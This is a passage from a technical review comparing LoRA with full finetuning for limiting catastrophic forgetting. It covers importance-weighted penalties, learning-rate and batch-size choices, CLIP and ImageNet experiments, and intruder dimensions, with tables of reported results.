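An L2 penalty of (λ/2)(‖A‖² + ‖B‖²) amounts to a penalty of λ‖AB‖∗ once the two matrices are balanced. The nuclear norm ‖AB‖∗ is the sum of the strengths of the change's directions, whereas L2-SP penalizes the sum of their squares. A change with one direction of strength 10 and a change with four directions of strength 5 both have squared strengths that add up to 100, so L2-SP penalizes them equally, but their nuclear norms are 10 and 20. Decay on LoRA's matrices therefore favors changes concentrated in a few directions, and can push the effective rank well below r. With AdamW's decoupled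 decay, the identity is only a guide. Concentration doesn't necessarily help retention, because forgetting depends on how steeply the old loss rises along those few directions.

### An importance-weighted penalty inside LoRA

Sliwa and colleagues designed LaLoRA to deal with that problem. It adds an EWC-style penalty to LoRA so that training avoids directions in which the old loss is steep. Before finetuning, they estimate the diagonal Fisher information for the entries of LoRA's two thin matrices. During finetuning, they penalize each entry's squared distance from its starting value, weighted by that entry's estimate. Because the matrices are small, this takes far less compute than applying EWC to the whole model.

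LoRA starts with one thin matrix filled with random entries and the other with zeros. The gradient for the random matrix passes through the initially zero matrix, so every importance estimate for the random matrix is also zero. The diagonal form of the penalty can therefore restrain only the matrix that starts at zero. That is enough to keep the product of the two matrices small, at least as long as the random matrix doesn't grow much.

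The team finetuned Llama 3.2 3B on GSM8K's training problems with r = 16. They measured retention as the average accuracy on the three tests used in the 2024 study. For comparison, they ran plain LoRA and LoRA with an unweighted squared penalty, which is L2-SP applied to the thin matrices. They selected two strengths for each penalty on validation data, one that favored retention and one that favored learning. The table shows averages and standard deviations over three runs.

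| Method | Retention (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain LoRA | 60.9 ± 0.9 | 24.8 ± 0.7 |
| Unweighted penalty, favoring learning | 63.3 ± 0.4 | 24.8 ± 1.4 |
| Unweighted penalty, favoring retention | 65.7 ± 0.0 | 18.4 ± 3.6 |
| LaLoRA, favoring learning | 63.5 ± 0.4 | 25.3 ± 2.3 |
| LaLoRA, favoring retention | 64.9 ± 0.1 | 24.0 ± 1.7 |

LaLoRA retained 4.0 points more than plain LoRA, and the difference in learning was well within the variation between runs. Even the unweighted penalty retained 2.4 points more than plain LoRA without reducing learning. The importance estimates made hardly any difference at the settings that favor learning, but they mattered at high retention, where the unweighted penalty lost more than 6 points on GSM8K and LaLoRA lost less than 1.

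Low rank is therefore not a complete protection against forgetting. All five rows of the table use the same rank, so the extra retention must come from something else about the weight change, such as its size or direction. Consistent with this, plain LoRA changed important and unimportant entries by similar amounts, while LaLoRA hardly changed the most important 10% of entries and made most of its changes elsewhere. Sanyal and colleagues also found that LoRA left room for improvement. Combining it with FLOW on Gemma raised all four scores, including MMLU from 44.3% to 47.7%.

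LaLoRA's results call for caution for two reasons. First, the importance estimates used data from the same three benchmarks that measured retention. Sliwa and colleagues partly answer this objection by showing that estimates from WinoGrande alone, or from ARC-Challenge alone, reduced forgetting on all three. But the three tests are fairly similar, so it is uncertain whether the protection extends to skills such as programming. Second, the models may not have learned much, and old skills are easier to preserve when the new task requires smaller changes. The finetuned models scored about 25% on GSM8K. Sanyal and colleagues measured roughly the same score for the base model before any finetuning, although they included five worked examples in the prompt.

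Curvature estimates that included interactions between weights did not improve on the diagonal one, and a single batch from each benchmark was nearly as good as two or three. If such a rough estimate is enough, most of the 27 hours that Song and colleagues measured may be unnecessary, at least inside LoRA.

### Other tests of penalties inside LoRA

Song and colleagues measured retention as perplexity on the Pile, a large collection of general text. Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better. They trained LoRA at r = 8 on questions about science, everyday physics or medicine. On GPT-J, average perplexity over the three tasks rose from 3.28 to 3.49 with plain LoRA and to 3.41 with EWC added. EWC thus prevented a bit more than a third of the increase, but it slightly lowered average accuracy on the new tasks, from 61.7% to 60.7%. On a Llama 3 model with 3 billion weights,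 plain LoRA raised perplexity from 4.94 to 5.17, but adding EWC brought it down to 4.88, below the base model's value. The Llama result is harder to interpret because retention alone can't explain an improvement over the base model.

They also proposed a measure of importance that takes less compute. It requires a first round of LoRA training on general text, and records how much each weight's movement contributes to reducing the loss. This took a little over an hour. The penalty then pulls toward the weights at the end of that round rather than toward the base model. This method gave the lowest perplexity on every task, but the first round had also trained the models on the kind of text used to measure retention. That training alone was not enough on Llama, where the same first round without a penalty led to higher perplexity than plain LoRA.

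Murtaza, Nie and colleagues (2026), in *When Synthetic Data Hurts*, found almost no difference between penalties. They finetuned a small model that searches a catalog of 34,396 procedures for AI agents, using LoRA with L2-SP, EWC or one of two penalties on the model's outputs. On the new data, the four versions returned 60.7% to 60.8% of the right procedures in their top ten results. All four matched the original model on a small set of real tasks, where LoRA without a penalty had dropped from 85% to 65%. But the runs without a penalty used at least twice the rank and four times the learning rate, and adapted more of the model's matrices, so the milder training of the penalized runs could explain the whole improvement.

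Their version of L2-SP also averages the squared distances over all trained weights, whereas Sanyal and colleagues add them up. For a LoRA with 2 million trained weights, a coefficient of 10⁻³ in the summed penalty is equivalent to 2,000 in the averaged one. Copying a coefficient from the summed version to the averaged one can therefore leave the penalty with practically no effect.

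## Comparisons that vary the learning rate

The 2024 study chose learning rates only by how well each method learned the new task. A serious objection to LoRA's advantage is therefore that full finetuning may have forgotten more only because its learning rate was needlessly high. Most of the 2026 studies relevant to this objection support some version of it, but two report large advantages for LoRA or find that a low rate sacrifices too much learning.

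### LoRA and full finetuning over a grid of rates

Liu and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used GPT-2-small, which has about 123 million weights and is small enough to pretrain from scratch. They pretrained two copies on 8 billion tokens of web text each, one with AdamW and one with Muon, a newer optimizer whose updates use nearly all the directions of a weight matrix. The team then finetuned both copies on MetaMathQA, Magicoder and Alpaca (a collection of general instructions). They measured learning by the loss on held-out examples of the new data, and forgetting by the loss on held-out web text.

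On MetaMathQA, they compared full finetuning at four learning rates with LoRA at five learning rates for each of four ranks between 4 and 128. They saved a checkpoint every 300 steps over about 6,100 steps. For every LoRA checkpoint, some full finetuning checkpoint had learned at least as much and forgotten less. This advantage did not come from a larger search, since LoRA had more runs. Higher ranks generally gave LoRA a better tradeoff between learning and forgetting, the opposite of what one would expect if low rank itself protected against forgetting.

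Liu and colleagues repeated the comparison on Llama-2-7B with one epoch of MetaMathQA, measuring both learning and forgetting by benchmark accuracy. The learning rates ran from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ for full finetuning and from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 5 × 10⁻⁴ for LoRA at ranks 16, 64 and 256. Full finetuning with AdamW again had the best frontier. The 2024 pattern returned when they kept only the rate at which each method learned best. LoRA at r = 64 also forgot more than LoRA at r = 256 there, probably because training at r = 256 had failed at the highest rate, so its best remaining rate was lower and caused less forgetting.

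This result is limited because LoRA and full finetuning were already close to a tie on mathematics in the 2024 study, and LoRA's large advantage appeared on code. Liu and colleagues list LoRA settings only for MetaMathQA, on both models, so they apparently did not repeat the comparison on code at any size. A lower learning rate would probably have reduced the forgetting on Magicoder, where full finetuning ran at five times its MetaMathQA rate, but no one has shown that it would close the whole gap in forgetting when both methods learn equally well.

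### The choice of optimizer

The GPT-2 experiments also compared optimizers. On all three datasets, the models pretrained with AdamW and Muon each had the best frontier when finetuned with the same optimizer used to pretrain them. Models finetuned with plain stochastic gradient descent learned the new data reasonably well but forgot much more.

Liu and colleagues explain this with a simplified version of the curvature formula. For a layer that receives inputs x, they take the rise in the old loss to be proportional to

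½ E‖ΔW x‖²

where E is an average over pretraining text. Forgetting is then small if the weight change hardly alters the layer's outputs on old text. An Adam step moves each weight by about η, so it can change any one output by at most about η Σⱼ|xⱼ|. Take two inputs of length 1, one with a single entry of 1 and the other with 100 entries of 0.1. The limit is η for the first and 10η for the second. Pretraining with AdamW produced activations with fewer large entries than pretraining with Muon did, so they are closer to the first case, where Adam's steps do less damage.

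From this they prove, under strong assumptions, that the pretraining optimizer gives a nearly optimal trade-off, and they argue that LoRA's product of two thin matrices generally can't take the best form. The assumptions treat tendencies in the activations as exact, so the theorem is more an explanation than a guarantee. It does help to rule out the use of LionW as a reason for full finetuning's poor results in 2024, because Llama-2-7B was pretrained with AdamW and the theory puts Lion in the same family as Adam.

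Finetuning with the same optimizer used in pretraining does not always make a model learn well. The Muon model began with lower loss on all three new datasets, but after finetuning with Muon it was only slightly ahead of the all-AdamW model on Magicoder and slightly behind on MetaMathQA. In a separate test on text with half the passages scrambled, a model trained with Muon recalled the next token of a scrambled passage 65.0% of the time, compared with 55.8% for AdamW, but did slightly worse on normal passages (88.9% against 90.1%). Liu and colleagues suspect that Muon memorizes data before learning its patterns, which would hurt on small finetuning sets.

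### Why a higher rate costs more at the same loss

A lower rate could reduce forgetting simply because the model learns less. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* tests this by comparing runs at the same training loss. The researchers finetuned four models with about a billion weights each (two generations of OLMo, plus Hubble and Gemma 3) on replies from a dataset of helpful and harmless conversations. They held the rate constant after 20 warmup steps and used no weight decay. Training continued until the validation loss stopped improving, up to a limit of 30,000 steps. They measured retention as average accuracy on six multiple-choice tests, including the three from the 2024 study.

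At any given training loss, the models trained at higher learning rates had lower retention. Their internal activations had also moved further from the base model's, as measured by the average angle between the main directions in which each model's activations vary and those of the base model. Most of the difference between learning rates appeared early in training.

To find out why, they measured what would have happened at each of the first 100 updates if the model had taken only part of the step. As the step got longer, the angle grew roughly in proportion, while the loss fell quickly at first and then more slowly, because a long step starts to overshoot. Long steps therefore reduce the loss less for each unit of drift.

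Suppose a step of length s lowers the new loss by s − ½s² and moves the activations by s. A step of 0.1 lowers the loss by 0.095, and a step of 0.5 lowers it by 0.375. The activations therefore drift by 1.05 per unit of loss reduction with the short step and 1.33 with the long one. If later steps behave the same way, a run of long steps causes about 27% more drift than a run of short steps that reaches the same loss. This mechanism doesn't depend on the random jitter that Luo and colleagues identified in their grammar models, and both could operate at once.

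The base model matters too, because a learning rate that is gentle for one model may overshoot in another whose loss is sharper. Sharpness rose during pretraining in the models the researchers examined, and in SmolLM3-3B and Apertus 8B it jumped when the pretraining learning rate began to fall. Finetuning SmolLM3 at a fixed rate also caused more forgetting when it started from checkpoints after that point. However, when the researchers continued pretraining SmolLM3 for 2,000 steps with and without a falling rate, sharpness was similar in both runs. They suspect that the runs were too short or that their substitute data behaved differently. It is therefore uncertain whether the falling rate caused these changes, but the correlation is reason enough not to copy a finetuning rate from one model to another.

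A run at a higher learning rate may also do better on new examples than a run at a lower rate with the same training loss, so the researchers decline to recommend a balance between forgetting and test performance. On a second dataset, Tülu 3, most of the forgetting happened at the very start, and retention then stayed nearly level.

### Choosing settings for retention

In *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026) studied full finetuning of models that already followed instructions. They first repeated the settings behind two earlier reports of severe forgetting, then changed only the learning rate and the batch size (the number of examples per step). The table shows changes in test scores from the starting model, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

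| Model | New task | Learning rate, batch size | Learning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 128 | +9.3 | −33.0 |
| | | 10⁻⁵, 16 | +12.1 | +0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | IFEval | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 128 | +22.6 | −25.9 |
| | | 5 × 10⁻⁶, 32 | +18.2 | −1.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU | 10⁻⁴, 128 | +4.3 | −24.0 |
| | | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 16 | +6.2 | −2.7 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | IFEval | 10⁻⁴, 128 | +26.3 | −20.8 |
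| | | 2 × 10⁻⁵, 16 | +24.6 | −3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Tool use | 5 × 10⁻⁵, 64 | +26.1 | −10.7 |
| | | 10⁻⁵, 16 | +25.1 | −1.4 |

IFEval tests whether a model obeys precise instructions, such as a word limit. On MMLU, the gentler settings produced more learning and less forgetting. On the other tasks, they reduced learning by 1 to 4.4 points and prevented most of the forgetting.

The gentler runs were not simply shorter. In the first pair, the low-rate run took eight times as many steps, each a fifth as long. If all the steps had pointed the same way, it would have moved 1.6 times as far as the high-rate run. With random directions it would have moved only 0.57 times as far, and since forgetting grows roughly with the square of distance, it would have forgotten about a third as much. In fact it forgot nothing, so less random movement can explain only part of the difference. (The estimate is rough,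 partly because smaller batches make the gradients noisier.)

Joshi and colleagues also looked for a warning sign of forgetting that a developer could monitor without testing old skills. Neither the distance the weights had moved nor the loss on the new task noticeably distinguished the runs with catastrophic forgetting from the others.

### How the selection rule changes the result

For their main experiment, Joshi and colleagues ran all 21 combinations of seven learning rates and three batch sizes on Qwen2.5 7B, with two epochs on chemistry questions, tool use or questions from the US bar exam. They tracked nine groups of old skills. Let ΔL be the gain on the new task and ΔR the change in the average score on old skills, which is negative when the model forgets. They compared three rules for choosing a run:

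- the highest ΔL
- the highest ΔL + ΔR
- the highest ΔL among runs that forget no more than a fixed number of points

| New task | Highest ΔL | Highest ΔL + ΔR | Highest ΔL with at most 2 points forgotten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | learns 36.8, forgets 8.5 | learns 34.6, forgets 1.4 | learns 34.6 |
| Tool use | learns 28.5, forgets 2.8 | the same run | learns 25.1 |
| Bar exam | learns 23.3, forgets 9.9 | the same run | learns 7.3 |

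On chemistry, choosing the learning rate by performance on the new task alone gained 2.2 points of learning and lost 7.1 points of retention. Comparing methods by this rule would suggest that full finetuning forgets badly, although another run learned nearly as much and forgot very little. Changing the rule doesn't help on the bar exam, where full finetuning had to forget almost 10 points to learn 23. Limiting forgetting to 2 or 3 points reduced the gain to 7.3. Self-distillation, in which the model learns from its own answers, gained 18.5 points within the 3-point limit. Low learning rates therefore avoid much needless forgetting but do not remove the trade-off between learning and retention.

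The sum of ΔL and ΔR is also only one possible way to balance the two. Because ΔR averages nine groups of skills, a loss of 19 points in one group lowers the sum by only about 2 points. In the run that the rule selected for the bar exam, accuracy on competition mathematics fell from 72.3% to 52.9%. A developer who needs the model to do mathematics would reject that run.

In the same run, the HellaSwag score fell by only 1.1 points and the WinoGrande score did not fall, so two of the three retention tests from the 2024 study would have missed nearly all the damage. Across the three new tasks, the highest learning rate lowered scores by 20 to 49 points on tests that require written answers and by 3 to 8 points on multiple-choice tests. Joshi and colleagues leave open whether the model had lost the knowledge or only the ability to produce a usable answer.

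Joshi and colleagues also tried a shorter search that needed four runs per task instead of 21. They started with the smallest batch and ran a binary search over the seven learning rates, moving to lower rates when forgetting exceeded 2 points and to higher rates otherwise. The search found the run with the highest sum for chemistry and tool use, and one 2.7 points worse for the bar exam. Using only three of the nine groups of skills (general knowledge, mathematics and refusal of harmful requests) led to the same choices as using all nine.

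Joshi and colleagues credit an earlier paper, *SFT Doesn't Always Hurt General Capabilities* by Jiacheng Lin and colleagues, with showing that smaller learning rates can limit the loss of general skills while achieving similar performance on the new task. Neither result settles the dispute over LoRA, which Joshi and colleagues did not test. But they show that changing the learning rate and batch size can reduce forgetting in full finetuning by more than 30 points, which is larger than the gap on Magicoder in the 2024 study.

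### When a low rate learns too little

Low learning rates did much worse in the experiments in *Fine-Tuning Without Forgetting via Loss-Adaptive Learning Rates* (Prashant, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). In one task, models learned facts about 200 invented authors, so the base model could not have known them. The table gives accuracy on questions about those authors and the average change on four tests of skills the models already had.

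| Method | Qwen3-4B: learning | Qwen3-4B: retention | Llama-3-8B: learning | Llama-3-8B: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 53.5 | 0 | 52.8 | 0 |
| Full finetuning | 83.5 | −9.6 | 83.3 | −9.0 |
| Full finetuning, small rate | 65.8 | −1.5 | 69.5 | −1.4 |
| Penalty toward θ₀ | 83.5 | −5.4 | 82.8 | −6.4 |
| LoRA | 82.3 | −7.4 | 82.0 | −5.3 |
| FINCH | 83.3 | +0.1 | 84.3 | −1.2 |

The small learning rate prevented most of the forgetting, but the models made only 41% and 55% of the progress they made with ordinary full finetuning. With LoRA, they made about 95% of that progress and forgot somewhat less than with full finetuning. The penalty for moving away from the base model worked about as well as LoRA, though Qwen forgot less with it and Llama forgot more. However, these results don't show the best tradeoffs between learning and forgetting that full finetuning can achieve.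 Prashant and colleagues chose each method's checkpoint by its score on the new task, and models fully finetuned at an intermediate rate might have learned nearly as much as with LoRA while forgetting less.

FINCH, their own method, is full finetuning with a different learning-rate schedule. It learned more than LoRA and forgot less on both models. The usual schedule reaches its highest rate soon after the start, when the loss on the new data is also high. FINCH instead sets

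η = η_base / √L̄

where L̄ is a running average of the training loss, and caps the rate when the loss becomes very small. At a loss of 4 the rate is half of η_base, and at a loss of 0.25 it is twice η_base. The rate therefore rises as the model learns.

Prashant and colleagues derive this rule from an upper limit on how much one step can raise the old loss:

C₁ η √L + C₂ η² L

Here C₁ and C₂ are constants. The argument is that a step changes the model's old predictions by an amount limited by η times the length of the gradient, and that this length is at most proportional to √L. Dividing the rate by √L therefore keeps the limit constant throughout training. The proof covers plain gradient descent, but the experiments used AdamW, so it explains less about them. The schedule does also fit the finding that most of the drift caused by a high rate comes early in training.

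These results support a modified form of the objection. A uniformly low learning rate may be a poor substitute for LoRA when the new material is unfamiliar, but full finetuning can still do better than LoRA if the rate is low at the right time.

### Large advantages for LoRA in CLIP

The strongest evidence for LoRA comes from an image model. CLIP learns to match images with written descriptions, so it can classify images into categories it was never specifically trained on. *Diagnosing Zero-Shot Forgetting in CLIP Fine-Tuning* (Xia, 2026) finetuned CLIP on small sets of images and then tested it on CIFAR-100, a standard image collection with 100 categories. Retention is the percentage of CLIP's original CIFAR-100 accuracy that remained after finetuning. Both methods were run at the same four learning rates, from 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁴, and the table shows results at the rate with the best validation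 accuracy on the new images.

| New images | Full finetuning: accuracy | Full finetuning: retention | LoRA, r = 8: accuracy | LoRA, r = 8: retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite photos (EuroSAT) | 97.2 | 41.2 | 95.2 | 86.4 |
| Cats and dogs (Pets) | 88.3 | 21.8 | 89.9 | 97.7 |
| Textures (DTD) | 71.8 | 21.4 | 71.2 | 85.0 |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 94.6 | 7.0 | 80.8 | 67.2 |

LoRA learned much less than full finetuning on traffic signs, so that comparison is inconclusive. On the other three sets, the two methods were within 2 points of each other in accuracy, and LoRA retained far more. Choosing the learning rate by accuracy alone does not explain the gap in retention on satellite photos. Full finetuning retained only 55.0% there even at its lowest rate, while LoRA retained 86.4% at a rate more than 30 times as high. A still lower rate might have improved full finetuning's retention,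 but it would probably have reduced accuracy somewhat.

It is less clear that low rank made the difference, because Xia added LoRA only to the query and value matrices of the attention layers, while full finetuning changed the whole image encoder. The location of the change had a large effect in another of Xia's experiments. Training only the last block at 10⁻⁴ changed the encoder's weights more than full finetuning at 3 × 10⁻⁵ did, but retained 83.8%, compared with 22.3% for full finetuning. On all four datasets, LoRA did best at the highest learning rate in the grid, so the table may not show the setting where it learns most. Higher rates might have increased both its learning and its forgetting.

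Full finetuning could also catch up with LoRA after training. When Xia moved the fully finetuned weights halfway back to the base model, retention on satellite photos rose from 43.9% to 90.8%, with 94.5% accuracy on the new images. LoRA had slightly higher accuracy and slightly lower retention. Lowering the learning rate within the tested range did not make full finetuning this competitive on this dataset.

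### LoRA against other adapters

Li, Lu and Liu (2026), in *Are Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning Methods Really Different?*, compared LoRA with five other methods that train a small number of added weights. DoRA trains the size and direction of each row of the weight matrix separately. PiSSA and MiLoRA start the thin matrices from the strongest and weakest singular directions of W₀, respectively. OFT and HRA rotate W₀ instead of adding to it. They chose each method's learning rate by performance on validation data for the new task, then ran training three times with each selected setting.

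LoRA forgot least in 9 of 12 settings: four of six in mathematics, both in code, and three of four in teaching an image generator to draw a particular cat. For the language models, forgetting was measured by the rise in loss on encyclopedia text. When Llama 3.1 8B was trained on code, this loss rose by 0.011 with LoRA and by 0.043 with PiSSA, the largest rise among the six methods. PiSSA scored higher than LoRA on one of the two code tests (40.5% versus 37.0%) and slightly lower on the other.

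The learning rate can easily reverse such a ranking, as one exception shows. With the smallest adapters on Qwen2.5-7B in mathematics, LoRA had its best validation accuracy at a high learning rate, and at that rate it forgot the most. Li and colleagues did not test full finetuning, so their results make LoRA a sensible choice among adapters but don't show whether it forgets less than full finetuning.

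They also reviewed 64 papers that compare methods of this kind. Only seven clearly documented choosing each method's learning rate from at least three candidates using separate validation data. Only nine reported how much both methods' results varied between training runs. Many published rankings could therefore reflect the settings as much as the methods.

### An image comparison that favors full finetuning

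LoRA did worse than full finetuning in another comparison. *Least but not Last* (Quercia, Bangun and colleagues, 2026) finetuned an ImageNet classifier on 11 other image collections for up to 200 epochs. LoRA at r = 32 lost more ImageNet accuracy than full finetuning on 9 of the 11. The average loss was 8.8 points with LoRA and 7.1 with full finetuning, and LoRA was also slightly less accurate on the new images (88.6% against 89.2%). The largest difference in ImageNet accuracy came after finetuning on textures, where LoRA lost 19.7 points and full finetuning lost 9.9.

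The main comparison used one learning rate, 2 × 10⁻⁵. That is in the range where Xia's fully finetuned models did best, but LoRA usually needs a higher rate. In the 2024 study, the rate chosen for LoRA was four to ten times the rate for full finetuning on three of the four main datasets. The result is surprising because a low rate would be expected to make LoRA forget less. The very long training may explain this, since LoRA also protected less against forgetting with more epochs in the 2024 study.

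Quercia and colleagues found that how LoRA's thin matrices were initialized mattered more than the choice between LoRA and full finetuning. Initializing them from singular directions about a third of the way down the ranking from strongest to weakest reduced average forgetting to 2.6 points, with an accuracy of 89.2%. The rank and learning rate were the same as for ordinary LoRA. But one of LoRA's matrices normally starts at zero, so the same learning rate changes the full weight matrix differently under the two initializations, and part of the improvement may be a learning-rate effect.

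### Why the comparisons disagree

The studies that compare LoRA with full finetuning differ in several ways at once.

| Study | Model | New data | Retention measured on | How they set the learning rate | Better retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | GPT-2, Llama-2-7B | Mathematics | Web text, general benchmarks | Full frontier over a grid | Full finetuning |
| Prashant and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, Llama-3-8B | Invented authors | Four general benchmarks | Best learning | LoRA, by 2 to 4 points |
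| Xia | CLIP | Small image sets | Untrained image categories | Best learning, shared grid | LoRA, by a wide margin |
| Quercia and colleagues | ImageNet classifier | 11 image collections | ImageNet | One shared rate | Full finetuning on 9 of 11 |

Choosing the learning rate by learning alone tends to favor LoRA, because in full finetuning the last small gain in learning can cause a lot of forgetting. When Liu and colleagues changed only this rule, their result reversed. The rule can't fully explain LoRA's advantage, though, since full finetuning was still far behind at the lowest rate Xia tested.

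The two image studies found opposite results, possibly in part because they tested different types of old skill. CLIP classifies CIFAR-100 images by comparing them with text, and Xia kept the text side frozen. Full finetuning can easily disturb the match between images and text. Xia's runs were also short, with six epochs on fewer than 2,000 images, and applied LoRA to only some of the matrices. Testing both models with the same range of learning rates, training lengths and adapted matrices could separate these explanations.

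For language models, the evidence suggests that the learning rate explains a large part of the advantage LoRA showed in 2024. How large a part is uncertain, and code most needs testing. The decisive experiment would finetune Llama-2-7B on Magicoder again, with full finetuning at 5 × 10⁻⁶, 10⁻⁵ and 2 × 10⁻⁵ as well as the original 5 × 10⁻⁵, and compare retention when the models score about 50% on HumanEval.

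### Weight decay and dropout at other learning rates

These studies did not test weight decay and dropout as thoroughly. Liu and colleagues set weight decay to zero in finetuning and fixed dropout at 0.1 for GPT-2 and zero for Llama. The study of training loss in the billion-weight models and the one by Joshi and colleagues also used no weight decay. Xia fixed weight decay at 0.01, as did Quercia and colleagues.

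The objection about learning rates weakens the evidence for LoRA's advantage more than it strengthens the case for weight decay and dropout. In 2024, these two regularizers failed to improve on plain full finetuning, presumably at the same learning rate, and lowering that rate would improve plain finetuning too. To be useful, a regularizer would have to preserve more of the model's earlier abilities than plain full finetuning does at its best learning rate, when both have learned the new task equally well.

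Dropout might behave differently at lower learning rates because training usually takes more steps, which gives the noise from its random masks more time to average out. This averaging would not necessarily protect old skills.

Weight decay needs more care because the two software conventions respond differently to a change in learning rate. If a developer lowers the rate by a factor of ten and trains for ten times as many steps, the total shrinkage stays about the same under PyTorch's convention, but under Composer's the weights keep shrinking by the same fraction per step for ten times as many steps. Under Composer's convention, a weight that the new data does not help maintain would lose 14% in the original run and about 79% in the longer one. A sweep that changed the learning rate but kept Composer's coefficient fixed would therefore make weight decay look worse at low rates for a reason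 unrelated to the learning rate. Varying the coefficient along with the rate, and including a pull toward θ₀ at the same strengths, would avoid this problem.

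## Which feature of low-rank adaptation limits forgetting

Liu and colleagues argue that full finetuning may match LoRA in some settings if it uses a lower learning rate. But LoRA retained more in several other comparisons, and the reason isn't obvious. LoRA differs from full finetuning in at least three ways. It limits the rank of the weight change, leaves many weights frozen, and trains the change as a product of two thin matrices, which alters the size and direction of each step. If only one of these protects old abilities, a developer could keep it and drop the others. For example, a developer could freeze part of a model without limiting the rank of changes to the rest.

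### The rank of the weight change

Researchers measure the rank of a weight change with singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a matrix W into independent pieces:

W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece maps one input direction, vᵢ, to one output direction, uᵢ, and multiplies its length by the singular value σᵢ. The input directions are perpendicular to one another, and so are the output directions.

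For example, the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the input (1, 1) into (3, 3), which points the same way and is three times as long. It leaves the input (1, −1) unchanged. Its singular values are therefore 3 and 1, and it is the sum of two pieces. The stronger piece has 1.5 in all four entries, and the weaker has rows (0.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 0.5). In most matrices, unlike this one, the output directions differ from the input directions.

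The exact rank is the number of singular values above zero, which is 2 in this example. That count is uninformative for a real weight change, because a little noise makes every singular value positive. Biderman and colleagues instead counted the fewest directions whose squared singular values add up to at least 90% of the total. The squares in the example are 9 and 1, so one direction is enough.

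They applied this measure to full finetuning on StarCoder-Python, at eight points between 250 million and 20 billion tokens. Even at the earliest point, the weight changes needed 10 to 100 times as many directions as a typical LoRA rank allows, and the number rose with further training. It was higher in the feedforward blocks than in attention, and higher in the middle layers than in the first and last.

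Biderman and colleagues caution that they measured the ranks only for continued pretraining on raw text, and that the ranks may be lower on question-and-answer data such as Magicoder, where LoRA had its largest advantage. They also note that full finetuning may produce a high-rank change even though a low-rank one would have worked equally well. Their noise test gives this possibility some support, since adding faint random noise to a weight matrix produced a pattern of singular values similar to that from full finetuning.

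Noise can dominate the 90% measure. Suppose half of the squared size of a change lies in 20 useful directions and the other half is noise, spread evenly over all 4,096. The useful directions supply 50%, and the other 40% needed to reach 90% must come from about 3,300 directions of noise. The measured rank would be in the thousands, although a LoRA with r = 20 could have made the useful part of the change.

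LoRA's rank setting can also be misleading. *Understanding LoRA Update Complexity Through Stable Rank* reports that LoRA updates often have a much lower stable rank than the chosen r. Stable rank is the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, or 10/9 ≈ 1.1 in the example above. A run at r = 256 may therefore put most of its change into a few directions. The paper also reports that LoRA often fails to approach full finetuning's updates even when r equals the full dimension of the matrix, and hypothesizes that optimization is the cause. If so, some differences between the two methods would remain even without a limit on rank.

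The retention scores are also no evidence that a lower rank protects better when learning is taken into account. After 4 epochs on Magicoder, LoRA had learned more at r = 256 than at r = 64 without forgetting more. Sliwa and colleagues reduced forgetting by adding a penalty while keeping the rank fixed. *Why LoRA Fails to Forget* (2026), which studies hidden backdoors that survive later finetuning, also concludes that low rank alone explains LoRA's behavior poorly.

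### Intruder dimensions

A low-rank change has to be strong in the few directions it uses. If one change spreads evenly over 16 directions and another of the same total size spreads over 2,000, each of the 16 is about 11 times as strong. Shuttleworth, Andreas and colleagues (2024), in *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning*, found that LoRA adds strong directions that the base matrix did not have, and called them intruder dimensions. To count them, they used the following procedure:

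1. Compute the SVD of the base matrix W₀ and of the finetuned matrix W.
2. Take the strongest output directions of W, usually the top ten.
3. Compare each one with every output direction of W₀ by cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles.
4. Count the direction as an intruder if even its best match falls below a threshold ε.
5. Add up the counts over all matrices in the model.

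A direction can match none of the base directions, even though together they span the whole space, because the space has so many dimensions. In 4,096 dimensions, a direction equally close to all the base directions has a cosine of only 1/64, or 0.016, with each. This couldn't happen in two dimensions, where every direction has a cosine of at least 0.71 with one of any two perpendicular directions.

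Shuttleworth and colleagues examined the Llama-2-7B checkpoints from the 2024 comparison and RoBERTa-base, a small language model that they finetuned on six classification tasks. Full finetuning made small adjustments to existing directions and almost never produced an intruder among the ten strongest, even with loose thresholds of 0.6 to 0.9. LoRA produced intruders in Llama-2-7B at ranks up to at least 256, but not at r = 2,048 on mathematics. The intruders appeared gradually and grew stronger during training. The random starting values of the thin matrices made no difference, but training only the matrix that starts at zero led to fewer intruders.

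Models with more intruders tended to forget more. In a sweep over learning rates on one RoBERTa task, the rank correlation between the number of intruders and the loss on pretraining text was 0.97. In the Llama checkpoints it was 0.59. The number of intruders did not correlate significantly with accuracy on the new task in either model. However, a higher learning rate or a longer run also makes the whole weight change larger, so these correlations can't establish that the intruders themselves cause the forgetting.

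The team therefore edited the finished models. In each matrix, they took the strongest intruder and rescaled it:

W_c = W₀ + ΔW − (1 − c)σuvᵀ

The factor c scales the intruder, from no change at c = 1 to complete removal at c = 0. In Llama-2-7B finetuned on MetaMathQA with r = 256, setting c to 0.3 reduced forgetting, measured by loss on pretraining text, by 33.3% and lowered test accuracy by 0.1%. In one of the RoBERTa models, setting c to 0.7 reduced forgetting by 33.2% and left accuracy unchanged. Making the intruders stronger increased forgetting.

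As a control, Shuttleworth and colleagues scaled down a neighboring direction of similar strength that came from the base model, and forgetting increased. This was expected, because weakening a base direction moves the model away from θ₀, while weakening an intruder mostly moves it back toward θ₀. A better control would shrink the whole weight change. By the quadratic estimate that worked well for weight averaging, moving all the weights 18% of the way back to the base model would also remove a third of the forgetting. It would lose about 3% of the improvement on the new task, or roughly 1.6 points on GSM8K for a model that gained 48. Scaling down the intruders lost less than that, so they probably do contribute more to forgetting than to learning, but the advantage over uniform shrinking may be modest.

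### Why LoRA can forget less anyway

Even if intruder dimensions cause forgetting and only LoRA has them, full finetuning can still forget more than LoRA through a different mechanism. The editing experiment tests only where LoRA's own forgetting comes from.

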